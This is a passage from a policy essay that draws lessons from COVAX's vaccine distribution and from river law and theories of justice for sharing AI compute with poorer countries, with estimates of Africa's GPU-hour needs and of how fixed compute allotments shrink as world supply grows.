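| End of 2021, all participants | 2 billion | Just under 1 billion, to 144 countries |
| End of 2021, subsidised countries | 950 million | 833 million |
| Early 2023, all participants | Up to 4 billion secured by the start of 2022 | 1.9 billion since the scheme began |

COVAX fell only 12% short of its target for subsidised countries, but most of the doses it delivered to them arrived in the last months of 2021. The delay hurt the poorest countries most because they had few other sources. COVAX supplied 79% of the vaccines that subsidised low-income countries received that year, compared with 1.3% for high-income participants.

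COVAX still got vaccines to poor countries faster than earlier efforts had. Ghana received doses on 24 February 2021, less than three months after rich countries began vaccinating, while poor countries had typically waited years for new vaccines.

### Why the doses came late

Rich countries had ordered first. By August 2020 the United States had deals with at least six developers that entitled it to 800 million doses if their vaccines succeeded, while COVAX had a contract with only one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. Britain ordered more than five doses per person. COVAX's designers had expected rich countries to buy for themselves, but not so quickly or in such large quantities.

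The Serum Institute was a sensible choice, since it was the world's largest vaccine maker and charged $3 a dose. Gavi, with money from the Gates Foundation, paid it $300 million in advance, partly to expand its factories. COVAX expected 64% of the doses in its first three allocation rounds to come from the company. In April 2021, during a deadly second wave of COVID-19, India halted vaccine exports. The Serum Institute went on to supply over 1.5 billion doses within India, so the investment increased world supply, but the Indian government decided who benefited.

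RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) attributes the shortage before 2022 mainly to dependence on a single source, while Cooper and colleagues put more weight on competition from rich countries. Both explanations hold, because India's decision created the gap and rich countries' earlier contracts made it hard to fill.

It is less clear whether late funding mattered. By December 2020 donors had pledged $2.4 billion for the subsidised countries, but only $400 million had arrived. Some officials said this delayed contracts, while others said no finished deal had to wait for cash. The second account fits the dates better, because COVAX signed with Moderna and Johnson & Johnson months after it had substantial funds.

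Most of COVAX's contracts had no enforceable delivery dates, so it could do little when a manufacturer was late. Several people interviewed by the evaluators believed that companies had served richer customers first, though no company admitted it. The low prices COVAX paid may have given manufacturers a reason to favor those customers.

Donations provided about half of the doses COVAX delivered in 2021. They included part of a very large supply of Pfizer's vaccine that the United States arranged from June. COVAX had not planned for donations, and each one needed an agreement between Gavi, the donor and the manufacturer. Some donated doses were so close to expiring that countries refused them.

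Many countries also struggled to administer the doses they received. Pfizer's vaccine needed ultra-cold storage and special syringes. Gavi approved $775 million for delivery costs in June 2021, but little of it had reached countries by the end of the year. In 2022, international agencies gave extra help to 34 countries where coverage was still below 10%. By then COVAX had more vaccine than countries wanted and was trying to renegotiate its orders.

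Brazil relied much less on COVAX. It bought many doses directly and invested about $350 million so that public institutes could make vaccines under agreements with AstraZeneca and the Chinese company Sinovac. These agreements supplied 55% of its doses, while COVAX supplied 3%. A country can sometimes learn to manufacture a scarce product, though it cannot create a cobalt deposit. But Brazil already had capable vaccine institutes, and very few countries have anything comparable for advanced chips.

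### A share of production under the Pandemic Agreement

The WHO's members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Under Article 12, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would sign contracts with the WHO and aim to make 20% of their production of vaccines, drugs and tests available to it during a pandemic. They would donate at least 10% of production and reserve the rest of that 20% at affordable prices.

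The share applies to production as it happens. This would address one of COVAX's main problems, which was that it had orders for fixed numbers of doses but no secure place in the queue. A company making 100 million doses a month would aim to provide 20 million of them that month, however many orders it had from rich countries. The number of doses provided would also rise with output, and this feature would matter even more for chips. But a contract with a manufacturer may not help if the manufacturer's government stops exports, as India's did.

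A similar share of AI chips would be extremely expensive. Twenty percent of all those sold by the end of 2025 would be about 4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what OpenAI was using. Even 1% would be 200,000 chips, worth $6 billion at the $30,000 each assumed earlier.

The vaccine share is not yet in force because governments have not agreed on the annex that sets out how the exchange would work. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is adopted, and in May 2026 they gave themselves another year to agree on it. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing models. African countries want to keep control of their samples and raw data and to bind users to share benefits from an early stage. The European Union wants to link existing laboratories and databases, with different conditions for different users.

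The main dispute is over contracts. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that several regional groups of developing countries called for standard contracts or legal certainty in September, and that the EU opposes such contracts. Indonesia's delegate said there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to". The EU's own model includes binding contracts, according to Buder, but the EU fears that imposing full obligations on everyone from the start of research would slow it down and burden small companies.

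The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without agreement, though Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on access and benefits. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) lists further rounds for January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms that members aim to finish in time for their assembly in May 2027.

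Even a finished annex might give poor countries less leverage than they hope. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing note from the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, Love (2026) points out that a company can often get the same pathogen from another source. It may also be hard to prove which sample a company used. Love would instead enforce the duty to share when a company seeks authorisation for its product or tries to sell it. Governments could do something similar with AI by requiring companies that sell in their markets to reserve some compute for poorer countries. The EU or India might manage this, but a company could stop serving a small country that tried it.

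### A Gavi for compute

In June 2025, at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting, Fabro Steibel of the Brazilian institute ITS Rio proposed a "Gavi for AI". Countries and foundations would buy scarce compute together, as Gavi's members do with vaccines. Digital Watch's *Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025) records that Steibel wanted three working groups, one each to manage the money, decide what to buy and decide how to share it. Steibel said that Brazil had only 0.2% of the world's computing power, but it needed access to compute more than it needed its own machines.

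Steibel added that serving countries that can pay as well as those that cannot helps sustain Gavi. The proposal included no budget or minimum amount of compute per country. Alisson O'Beirne, a Canadian official, came closest to a commitment by describing a $10 million network backed by Canadian and British agencies. According to the captions in IGF's *Bridging the Compute Divide A Global Alliance for AI* (2025), O'Beirne hoped that institutions in developing countries could get better rates by negotiating together.

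COVAX's prices only modestly support that hope. COVAX paid an estimated $6.75 a dose for Pfizer's vaccine, while high-income countries paid $20.85 on average. But lower-middle-income countries that bought directly paid about $7, and an African buyers' pool also paid $6.75, so most of the discount seems to have come from the drug industry's custom of charging poorer countries less. Cloud companies are under less pressure to do the same, especially when richer customers want all the chips they have.

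Pooling could still save small buyers money on negotiations and make suppliers take them far more seriously. If each of the 92 countries that COVAX subsidised wanted 500,000 GPU-hours a year, like the health ministry in the earlier example, together they would need 46 million hours. That is about 5,250 chips running continuously, compared with 57 for one ministry. At $3 an hour, the pool would pay $138 million a year, and a 20% discount would save it about $28 million. But it would use only 0.3% as much compute as OpenAI did at the end of 2025, so it could not outbid the largest buyers in a shortage.

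Vaccines and compute also differ in how long the need lasts. The country of 10 million in the earlier example needed 4 million doses to reach its 20% minimum. At COVAX's average price of $5.79 a dose, it would meet that target for about $23 million. The health ministry's compute costs only $1.5 million in the first year, but is needed every year. If the ministry's use doubled annually and prices stayed the same, the fifth year alone would cost $24 million. Better chips should make each calculation cheaper, but that may not reduce the bill. Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI told the forum that when the cost of serving the company's models fell, demand rose.

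Gavi's ordinary work is a closer comparison than COVAX because there are new children to vaccinate every year. But the number of births changes slowly, so Gavi can plan its budget and ask countries to pay more of the cost as they grow richer. A compute fund that did the same might leave countries with a cost that rises faster than their income.

The fund also could not count on surplus donations. Rich countries gave away vaccines once they had more than their people wanted, but AI companies keep finding uses for more compute. These companies might donate old chips, which use more electricity than new ones for the same work.

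Lau-Schindewolf suggested that not every country needs to secure chips if everyone can get the benefits of AI in other ways, such as through OpenAI's service on WhatsApp. OpenAI has a commercial interest in promoting this approach, but the approach would suit a ministry that only wants to use a finished model. A pool could buy API access as well as GPU-hours, and Steibel's second group would have to decide how much of each to buy.

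The pool's contracts would need to be stronger than COVAX's. Cooper and colleagues recommend having money available earlier and requiring manufacturers to disclose the order in which they serve customers. A compute pool could require the same disclosure from cloud companies, along with fixed delivery dates and compensation for delays. It should also avoid depending on one country the way COVAX depended on India. That would be difficult, because even if the pool rented Nvidia chips from American, European and Emirati companies, all three would be subject to American export controls.

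## Why access might be owed: need, equity and sovereignty

COVAX's founders hardly had to explain why poor countries should get vaccines, because people were dying without them. Access to compute is harder to argue for, since the same chip can be used to read X-rays or write advertisements. People who think rich countries owe others this access usually appeal to need, to fairness in how the world shares its wealth, or to a country's right to run its own affairs. The amount owed depends heavily on which of these grounds is used, and for Africa it ranges from a few hundred chips to several million.

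### Need and basic rights

The philosopher Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that some rights come first because people cannot enjoy any other right without them. Freedom of speech is of little use to someone who is starving. Shue counted subsistence among these basic rights, including clean water, enough food and minimal preventive health care. Society must guarantee them against "standard threats", and people elsewhere also have a duty to help those who go without. Applied to AI, the argument would be:

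1. Everyone has a right to subsistence, including basic health care.
2. In some places, AI is the only affordable way to provide part of that care.
3. Others could supply the compute at little cost to themselves.
4. They therefore have a duty to supply it.

The second premise is the weakest. A radiologist could read a patient's X-ray, or a foreign company's model could do it over the internet. The patient has a right to the reading, which becomes a claim to compute only where nothing else works as well, and often something else is more urgent. About 600 million Africans had no electricity in 2022, according to Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*. By Shue's own test, a clinic without electricity needs that before it needs compute.

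A defender can reply that people always need the means as well as the end. A country with a handful of radiologists cannot train hundreds more this year, so for now its patients' right to care may depend on a machine. Once hospitals rely on a foreign model, losing it also becomes what Shue calls a standard threat, a predictable danger to patients, and somebody should have a fallback ready. This is a good argument for reliable service, but it doesn't require the hospital to own chips.

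International river law gives priority to need. Under Article 10 of the UN Watercourses Convention (1997), no use of a river automatically comes before another, but when uses conflict, states must give special regard to "vital human needs". The negotiators recorded that they meant enough water to sustain life, including water for drinking and for growing food to prevent starvation. A similar rule for compute would put hospitals ahead of image generators in a shortage, but it would not oblige anyone to build a data centre for a country that had none.

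The rule is also narrow. *Rivers* (Criddle and Fox-Decent, 2026), a chapter on how states share rivers, describes Mexican pecan farmers who seized a dam in 2020 to save water for their orchards. The farmers' livelihoods depended on that water, but the negotiators did not have pecans for sale in mind. A start-up's training run is also a commercial use, closer to irrigating those orchards than to supplying drinking water.

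Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. Article 2(1) commits each state party to work towards the Covenant's rights to the maximum of its available resources, including through international assistance. Effoduh and colleagues argue from these two articles that closing the AI divide is a legal duty of cooperation, not charity. They propose judging any scheme by who benefits, who pays, who has a say in technical standards and whether it builds local capacity. A free API account might do well on the first two tests but give its users no say in standards and build no local capacity.

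This argument has legal limits. The Covenant lets states fulfil its rights gradually and does not specify how much any state must give. Article 15 also protects the material interests of authors of scientific work, which AI developers could cite in their favour. The United States, whose companies own most of the world's AI compute, signed the Covenant in 1977 but never ratified it, while China ratified it in 2001.

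In 2020 the UN committee that monitors the Covenant specified that states' core obligations under this right include ensuring access to applications of science that are critical to health and other Covenant rights. That would cover a diagnostic model that patients depend on, but it would be a stretch to apply it to a national programme for training new models.

### Africa's 2.5 million GPU-hours

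Arguments from need usually lack a number, but Shikoh Gitau, founder of the Kenyan technology company Qhala, gave one in New Delhi in February 2026. Gitau said that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year, or 7.5 million over three years, and had only 5% of this, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026).

Running about 285 chips continuously for a year would provide 2.5 million GPU-hours. The 5% that Africa already has equals about 14 chips. At the $30,000 a chip assumed earlier, all 285 would cost about $8.6 million. At the rate OpenAI was using compute at the end of 2025, it would use Africa's yearly requirement in less than an hour and a half.

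The estimate comes from a "compute demand index" that Gitau's team had just released. Two months earlier, Tsado and Miller (2025), in *Africa’s AI moment*, had put unmet demand for training models at 7 million GPU-hours over three years, counting researchers, start-ups and small firms, but did not explain their method. If Africa has 5% of the 7.5 million hours it needs, it lacks about 7.1 million, so the two figures may well have the same source. One possible source is the *Africa Green Compute Report*, which Miller's consultancy published in November 2025, according to Axum's *Insights*.

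The 5% figure has been applied to four different quantities, and it is unlikely that all of them are 5%. Tsado and Lee (2024), in *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power*, studied 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African online network. One percent had GPUs at work, and another 4% could pay for them in the cloud. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or a free Google service. A year later, the figure was being used for the share of AI innovators with reliable access to advanced compute. Gitau applied it to GPU-hours, and by August 2026 Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) was applying it to businesses that have the affordable AI they need.

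The estimate also apparently excludes most inference, which is what a hospital or tax office would mainly use, since Gitau described it as covering "training as well as research". The hypothetical health ministry described earlier would use 500,000 GPU-hours a year to read X-rays. If each of Africa's 54 countries had such a ministry, together they would need 27 million hours, almost 11 times the estimate.

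Other figures from the continent are far larger. Cassava Technologies, an African technology group, recently opened a site in Cape Town with 2,000 GPUs. Running all year, these could supply 17.5 million GPU-hours, seven times Gitau's figure. *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions* (Tredger, 2026) reports that a Cassava executive, Boyd Chislett, called this "not enough" and spoke of 40,000 GPUs needing more than 100 megawatts. Cassava sells compute, so it has a reason to give high figures. But Gitau also suggested in New Delhi that Burundi alone might need 50 megawatts. At Chislett's ratio, that would run about 20,000 GPUs, supplying 70 times as much compute as Gitau's estimate for all of Africa.

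The estimate is therefore best read as the amount existing researchers and small firms could use soon. At that scale, even modest gifts matter. In February 2026 Italy and its partners announced 1.5 million GPU-hours for 130 African innovators, according to the Embassy of Italy in Kenya's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). This is 60% of Gitau's yearly figure and averages about 11,500 hours per recipient. However, the recipients have no claim to another grant.

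### Equity and shared rivers

Equity arguments start from the size of the gap between rich and poor countries, so they could apply even where nobody's basic needs are at stake. River law shows how such a claim can become a legal duty. In the 1890s, Mexico complained that American farmers were draining the Rio Grande before it reached Mexican towns. The US attorney general, Judson Harmon, answered that a state's sovereignty within its own territory was absolute, so the United States could take as much water as it liked. Mexico could have used the same principle to object that taking the water interfered with its own territory.

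Courts later rejected both extremes. In a 1931 US Supreme Court case between New York and New Jersey over the Delaware River, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that New York had the physical power to cut off the water, but that using it to destroy the interests of the states downstream "could not be tolerated". Nor could New Jersey demand that the river arrive undiminished. Article 5 of the Watercourses Convention similarly requires countries to use a shared river in an "equitable and reasonable" way. Negotiators weigh the river's natural features, each country's social and economic needs and the effects on the others, so the shares need not be equal.

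In a 1906 treaty, the United States promised Mexico 60,000 acre-feet of Rio Grande water a year, about 74 million cubic metres, and Mexico gave up its earlier claims. In an extraordinary drought, the treaty lets the United States cut the delivery in the same proportion as it cuts supplies to American farms on the same irrigation system. A compute agreement could similarly guarantee a fixed amount in normal years and, in a shortage, cut it in the same proportion as the provider's domestic supply.

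However, equal sacrifice is hard for a government to enforce on its own citizens. Under a later treaty, Mexico also owes water to the United States, and the pecan farmers tried to keep that water in 2020. Mexico sent its National Guard to retake the dam, and a protester died in the clashes. A government that diverted chips from its own companies during a shortage would certainly face opposition too, although it would be less violent.

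The deeper difficulty with comparing chips to the Rio Grande is that people have to make chips. The river's water reaches Mexico unless someone upstream takes it, but chips get there only if someone designs, builds and ships them.

### Do producers have to share what they made?

The philosopher Charles Beitz made the best-known case for sharing natural resources in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). It has three steps:

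1. Nobody deserves to have been born above an oilfield or a copper deposit.
2. If countries' representatives had to agree on rules without knowing which resources their own country had, they would insist on sharing, to protect themselves against bad luck.
3. Resource-rich countries should therefore give resource-poor ones a fair chance to build just institutions and meet their people's basic needs.

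Thomas Pogge makes a more modest proposal in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002). His "global resources dividend" would let countries control their resources but require them to pay a small part of the value of any they use or sell into a fund for the world's poor. He suggested about 1% of world output, then roughly $300 billion a year. Pogge sees this mostly as a duty to stop doing harm, because he thinks rich countries impose economic rules that keep others poor. The common heritage regime in seabed law rests on a similar belief that no country earned the minerals.

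Chips are different because Nvidia's engineers designed them and TSMC built factories to make them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to treating products as though they had appeared from nowhere, because people have rights over what they make. On this view, if Nvidia's owners acquired their materials fairly and hired willing workers, other countries have no claim on Nvidia just because they lack chips.

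One answer is that chips also contain unearned resources, such as metals. These would justify only a small dividend, though, since most of a chip's value comes from design and manufacturing. Suppose the raw materials in a $30,000 chip were worth $300 (an invented figure). A 10% dividend on the materials would raise $30 a chip, or $600 million on the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The UN's planned AI fund could use the money, but it is only 0.1% of what the chips would cost at $30,000 each.

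Beitz had another argument that doesn't depend on natural resources. Trade and investment have tied countries into a single system of cooperation, he argued, and the rules of such a system should benefit its worst-off members. His argument would cover chips, whose makers rely on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and American software. But it works only if trade creates the same duties of justice as sharing a government, and many philosophers don't accept that it does.

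John Rawls, whose theory of justice Beitz was extending, was one of them. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls imagined two equally rich countries. One industrialises and saves while the other prefers a slower, pastoral life, and decades later the first is twice as wealthy. Rawls thought it wrong to tax the first to benefit the second. He did accept a duty to help "burdened societies" that lack the means to run decent institutions. Unlike Beitz's principle, this duty ends when those societies can manage their own affairs. The UN's planned AI fund, which could close once it met its goals, fits Rawls's view well.

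Rawls's example of a country that chooses to industrialize and another that chooses to stay pastoral fits Taiwan, which invested in chipmaking for decades. It fits Burundi poorly, because colonial rule and then civil war denied the country a free choice between the two. Still, a history like Burundi's does not by itself entitle a country to other people's chips, and under Rawls's duty of assistance, Burundi would receive help with institutions and skills before hardware.

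The entitlement of producers also counts against government restrictions on chip exports. If Nvidia may refuse a Brazilian customer because it owns its chips, it should also be free to accept one. Defenders of export controls therefore have to appeal to something else, such as security.

### Data, labour and minerals from poorer countries

Poorer countries can also claim to be producers. They supply some of what AI is made from, and anyone who contributes to a joint product should receive a fair return. Nozick's argument would not rule out this claim, because his argument also depends on who made what and on what terms.

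African countries already contribute to AI. Congo mines much of the world's cobalt. Tech workers in Kenya and Uganda have helped develop AI systems, often without recognition, according to OkayAfrica's *Africa Is Expanding Its Reach in Artificial Intelligence*. *Time* reported in 2023 that an OpenAI contractor paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label violent and abusive text. A report covered by Tech Economy warns that African clinical and behavioural data could leave the continent as raw material for foreign companies' models and come back under licence. Effoduh and colleagues note that some scholars call this pattern "digital colonialism".

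Developers have used a great deal of online text without paying for it. AI companies can answer that they paid the going rate for labour and minerals, but that settles little if the sellers had no real alternative. A stronger objection is that GPU-hours may be the wrong compensation. An underpaid worker in Nairobi has a claim to higher wages, and computing time for a Kenyan ministry would not raise that worker's pay. A claim based on contribution also does nothing for a country that contributed little, such as Tuvalu, which mines no cobalt and whose small population produces little data.

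A contract would avoid some of these problems. Andrew Sweet of the Rockefeller Foundation, who moderated the New Delhi session, credited Gitau with the idea that companies wanting African data should provide compute in return. A hospital network could agree to share scans in exchange for a set number of GPU-hours, with damages owed if the hours weren't delivered. But the scans belong, in an important sense, to the patients. Martin Tisné, who founded the public-interest AI venture Current AI, told the same session that it was "a complete tragedy" how little innovation there had been in sharing personal data while respecting privacy.

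### Sovereignty on both sides

Newly independent countries wanted control over the mines and oilfields that foreign companies still owned. In 1962 the UN General Assembly declared that peoples have "permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth and resources". The principle helps Congo, which may tax its cobalt, restrict exports or demand a chip-related investment in return, but it doesn't help a country without such minerals because it only protects what a country already has.

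Technological self-determination is a more ambitious idea:

1. A people has the right to govern itself.
2. It cannot do so if a foreign government or company can switch off the systems it relies on.
3. Countries will increasingly rely on AI in this way.
4. Each country should therefore control enough AI capacity to keep going if a supplier cuts it off.

Dennis and colleagues mention the UN's 2007 declaration on the rights of Indigenous peoples as a precedent that UN-led programmes might follow. The declaration affirms a right to self-determination but does not specify how much computing hardware that requires.

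Suppliers have sovereignty too, so the United States can say that deciding what leaves its territory is a basic power of government, much as Harmon said of the Rio Grande. If both sides have an absolute right, appealing to sovereignty cannot settle the dispute. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, calls the right to peaceful nuclear energy inalienable, but suppliers still choose their customers.

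The river cases offer a solution. In 1957 an arbitration tribunal considered a French plan to divert water from Lake Lanoux in the Pyrenees and return it before it reached Spain. Spain objected that it would come to depend on France for its water. The tribunal refused to give Spain a veto but held that France had to consult Spain in good faith and show real concern for Spanish interests. Criddle and Fox-Decent point out that the tribunal dismissed the worry about dependence because it found that France could not stop the water without seriously harming itself, so any threat to do so would be empty. The tribunal did not reject the worry in principle.

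That reasoning is less reassuring for buyers of compute. Nvidia or Washington could cut off Burundi and lose little revenue, so a threat to do so would be credible. The tribunal was also applying a treaty between neighbours, and no comparable treaty covers chips. But the tribunal's idea of fair dealing would transfer easily to compute. Suppliers could promise notice, consultation and a hearing before they withdraw access. Brazil had only three days' notice of the American licence requirements of November 2026.

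Even a country with its own data centre may have little control over it. Hung (2026) examined 46 AI infrastructure projects in Africa, worth $12.7 billion, that companies and governments announced between 2019 and 2025. Global data centre operators, large technology companies and development finance institutions dominated the investment. Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, criticised the belief that owning chips transforms lives, and argued that nobody can escape interdependence. He has a point, since even the United States relies on TSMC for its best chips. A smaller country can still reasonably want to survive a cut-off, by having a second supplier or a downloaded model and the staff to run it.

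Conditions on access can defeat this purpose, for example by tying a ministry to the donor's cloud. Dennis and colleagues observe that the leverage this creates is a danger to anyone who values self-determination but may be an advantage to a leading state with geopolitical aims. The donor and the recipient may therefore agree to the same programme with opposing aims.

Velasco and colleagues suggest weakening any one donor's leverage by pooling money from many donors and giving none of them more than 20% of the votes, so that any majority would need at least three. Their fund would also hold enough cash to cover 12 months of planned spending, which would give recipients a year to replace a donor that left.

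### What each ground would give Africa

Need supports a fixed minimum of access. Equity, on the simplest reading, supports a share in proportion to population, which for Africa would be 18% by Tsado and Miller's figure. Sovereignty supports control over the resources, and control is harder to measure than a minimum or a share.

| Ground | Entitlement | For Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Need | A fixed minimum | About 285 chips on Gitau's estimate; more if it covered public services, less if it covered only vital needs |
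| Equity | A proportional share | About 3.6 million H100-equivalents, 18% of those sold by the end of 2025 |
| Sovereignty | Control over a country's own capacity | Machines, staff and a second supplier for each of 54 countries |

The proportional share is more than 12,000 times the minimum. At $30,000 a chip it would cost $108 billion, and at Chislett's ratio it would need about 9 gigawatts of power. Rwanda's generating capacity is about 0.4 gigawatts, according to allAfrica. River law and Rawls's duty of assistance would both lead to a much smaller allocation, because they take account of what a country can use.

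The grounds also favour different countries. Japan has no claim from need, but its claim to self-determination is as good as Togo's. Shares proportional to population would give India about as much as Africa, though India's government already plans to provide more than 38,000 GPUs as public infrastructure. Firms have the weakest claim, because these rights belong to people, peoples or states.

Suppose a company offers to read a health ministry's X-rays for free for five years, through an API that runs on servers abroad. The ministry should accept if need is the test, because patients would benefit at once. A ministry concerned about sovereignty might instead hold out for its own chips, and patients would wait. Self-determination belongs to the people, but officials exercise it, and they may value control more than patients do. The ministry should probably accept and use the five years to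 prepare a fallback. Refusing would be easier to justify for a police database or a tax system, where foreign control is more dangerous and a delay is seldom fatal.

### Whether cash would be better

If people have a right to the benefits of compute, rather than to compute itself, giving them money seems more respectful because they can choose how to use it. A ministry could spend cash on nurses, but it can't use GPU-hours that way. Cash is also less likely to be wasted on unused equipment. Gitau, who once worked on digital projects for the African Development Bank, recalled computers that the bank had bought and nobody had switched on three years later. Nigeria ranks first in Africa on Gitau's index of demand for compute, but it lacks some of the power supply and institutions needed to run it.

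The same money buys less computing power in some places than in others. In May 2026, renting an H100 cost about $13.55 an hour in Africa, compared with a global average of $7.32, according to a price tracker quoted by allAfrica. Gitau's 2.5 million hours would cost $7.5 million at the illustrative $3 rate used elsewhere in these calculations, $18 million at the global average and $34 million at the African price. Buying a single GPU costs about 75% of yearly output per person in Kenya and 69% in Senegal, according to GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide*.

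A recipient with cash could rent abroad at the lower price, unless its laws require data to stay in the country or its currency is hard to exchange for dollars. Distance matters only for some uses. Shaun Seow of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance told the New Delhi session that sharing machines between India and Indonesia adds a delay of 50 to 100 milliseconds. That could annoy someone talking to a voice assistant, but it would not affect a week-long training run.

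Tsado and Lee prefer chips that African institutions own. They estimate that $1 million in cloud credits would support 10 start-ups for two years, each using an Nvidia A100 chip for five hours a day. The same money spent on hardware would support 15 start-ups, with twice the daily use, for at least five years. This comparison overstates the advantage of buying, because their cloud price works out at about $33 an hour, which is very high. The owned chips would supply about 274,000 A100-hours, equal to roughly 91,000 H100-hours. That is more than the 74,000 H100-hours that $1 million would rent at the average African price in 2026, but less than the 137,000 it would rent at the global average.

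Apart from price, Tsado and Lee add that African users of donated credits often have to wait until Americans have finished work, and that local engineers never learn to run a cluster. The World Bank also sees a reason to pay for compute in particular, because its benefits spread across the economy. A start-up deciding how to spend a cash grant will not count the benefits to other firms, so it may buy too little compute. This supports a compute subsidy for small firms and researchers, but it is a weaker argument against giving cash to a government, which can take the wider benefits into account.

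A fixed sum of money also buys fewer hours when compute is scarce. A guarantee could avoid this problem by letting the holder choose between hours and their market value. A ministry entitled to 500,000 GPU-hours could take $1.5 million if the price was $3 an hour, or $3 million if the price doubled. The same payment could serve as damages if the supplier failed to deliver, but money would not be an adequate remedy during an epidemic, when the ministry needed X-rays read that week.

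## Where comparisons with physical resources fail for compute

Nuclear fuel, orbital slots and river water are useful models for sharing compute because, at any given moment, chips are scarce in much the same way. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms. Chip capacity that one user takes up is unavailable to others, and whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Officials can also count chips, and very few companies make them. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency reported shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment, so for now extra chips for one country leave fewer for the others.

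The comparison gets worse the longer an agreement has to last, because a promise of 1,000 chips may mean something very different after three years, while a promise of 30 tonnes of reactor fuel means much the same thing after 20.

### A fixed allotment in a growing supply

One of the 180 geostationary slots will always be 1/180 of the total, but the supply of compute keeps multiplying. If a country starts with a share *s*<sub>0</sub> of the world's compute, keeps the same amount, and the world total multiplies by *g* each year, its share after *t* years is

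*s*<sub>t</sub> = *s*<sub>0</sub> ÷ *g*<sup>t</sup>.

In its latest estimate, from November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI also estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The second figure covers only new chips, but if additions keep growing at a steady rate, total capacity eventually grows at the same rate. Stanford HAI's figure of 3.3 is higher because it goes back to 2022 and so includes the surge of 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold.

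| Yearly growth in world compute | Share left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (a hypothetical slowdown) | 67% | 30% | 13% |
| 2.6-fold (latest estimate) | 38% | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| 3.3-fold (average since 2022) | 30% | 2.8% | 0.3% |

Under the American quotas, a capped country could import 50,000 H100s, about 0.25% of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. If world compute grows 2.6-fold a year, those chips will be 0.014% of the total three years later. To keep its original share, the country would need the equivalent of about 879,000 H100s.

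Growth could slow if power stations and chip factories can't keep up. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. Even with the hypothetical slowdown in the table, a country would lose two-thirds of its share in three years.

Matching the leaders at a single site is even harder for a government. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a country that built the world's largest data centre would, seven months later, have one only half the size of the leader's.

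Sharing compute could change how many chips companies make, whereas sharing a river doesn't affect rainfall. This adds a practical concern to the argument about producers' entitlement. Suppose chipmakers had to give away part of their output, and this cut growth in the world's compute from 2.6-fold to 2.5-fold a year. After five years, the world would have 18% less compute than otherwise. Paying chipmakers the market price for the guaranteed share would avoid this problem, since they would gain another customer.

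### Getting more from the same hours

A fixed allotment of compute can do more work over time, even as its share of the total falls, because developers find methods that need less compute. If the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, the same allotment can produce 27 times as many results after three years. The health ministry in the earlier example, which used 500,000 GPU-hours a year to read X-rays, would then need about 18,500 for the same number of scans, or slightly more than two chips running all year instead of 57.

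A third is an illustrative figure, but estimates for particular tasks are similar in size. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites research on software that recognises objects in photographs. From 2012 to 2022, the compute needed to train such software to 93% accuracy halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold improvement each year. The computing power that a dollar buys also doubled about every two years. Together these trends cut the cost of training by a factor of about 3.6 each year. Reaching that accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

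The cost of running a finished model has fallen even faster. Epoch AI estimates that, for a fixed level of performance, it has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. That range is too wide to be much help in setting a budget, so a fund would need to measure the cost of the specific service it wanted to guarantee.

New chips have also improved in ways that their peak speed doesn't show. According to Epoch AI, in the year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing a program) grew 4.6-fold. A country that kept the same chips would have kept 38% of its original share of computing capacity, but only 22% of its share of agentic inference capacity. An entitlement in H100-equivalents, which depend on peak speed, would not reflect this difference.

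Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of greater efficiency. The "access effect" lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. The "performance effect" increases the performance a given budget buys, which helps the leaders as well. Suppose one developer spends $1 million on training and another spends $1 billion, and efficiency triples in a year. The small developer can now train a model that would have cost $3 million the year before, and the large one a model that would have cost $3 billion. The large developer still has 1,000 times the budget, and the small one would need more than six years at this rate to match what its rival can do today.

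Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers' spending on compute is also growing, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

A minimum based on need therefore gets cheaper to supply as long as the need stays the same, while a share based on a country's position relative to others gets harder to maintain. A government that asks for "enough compute to read our X-rays" and one that asks for "1% of the world's compute" might need the same number of chips today but very different numbers in 2030.

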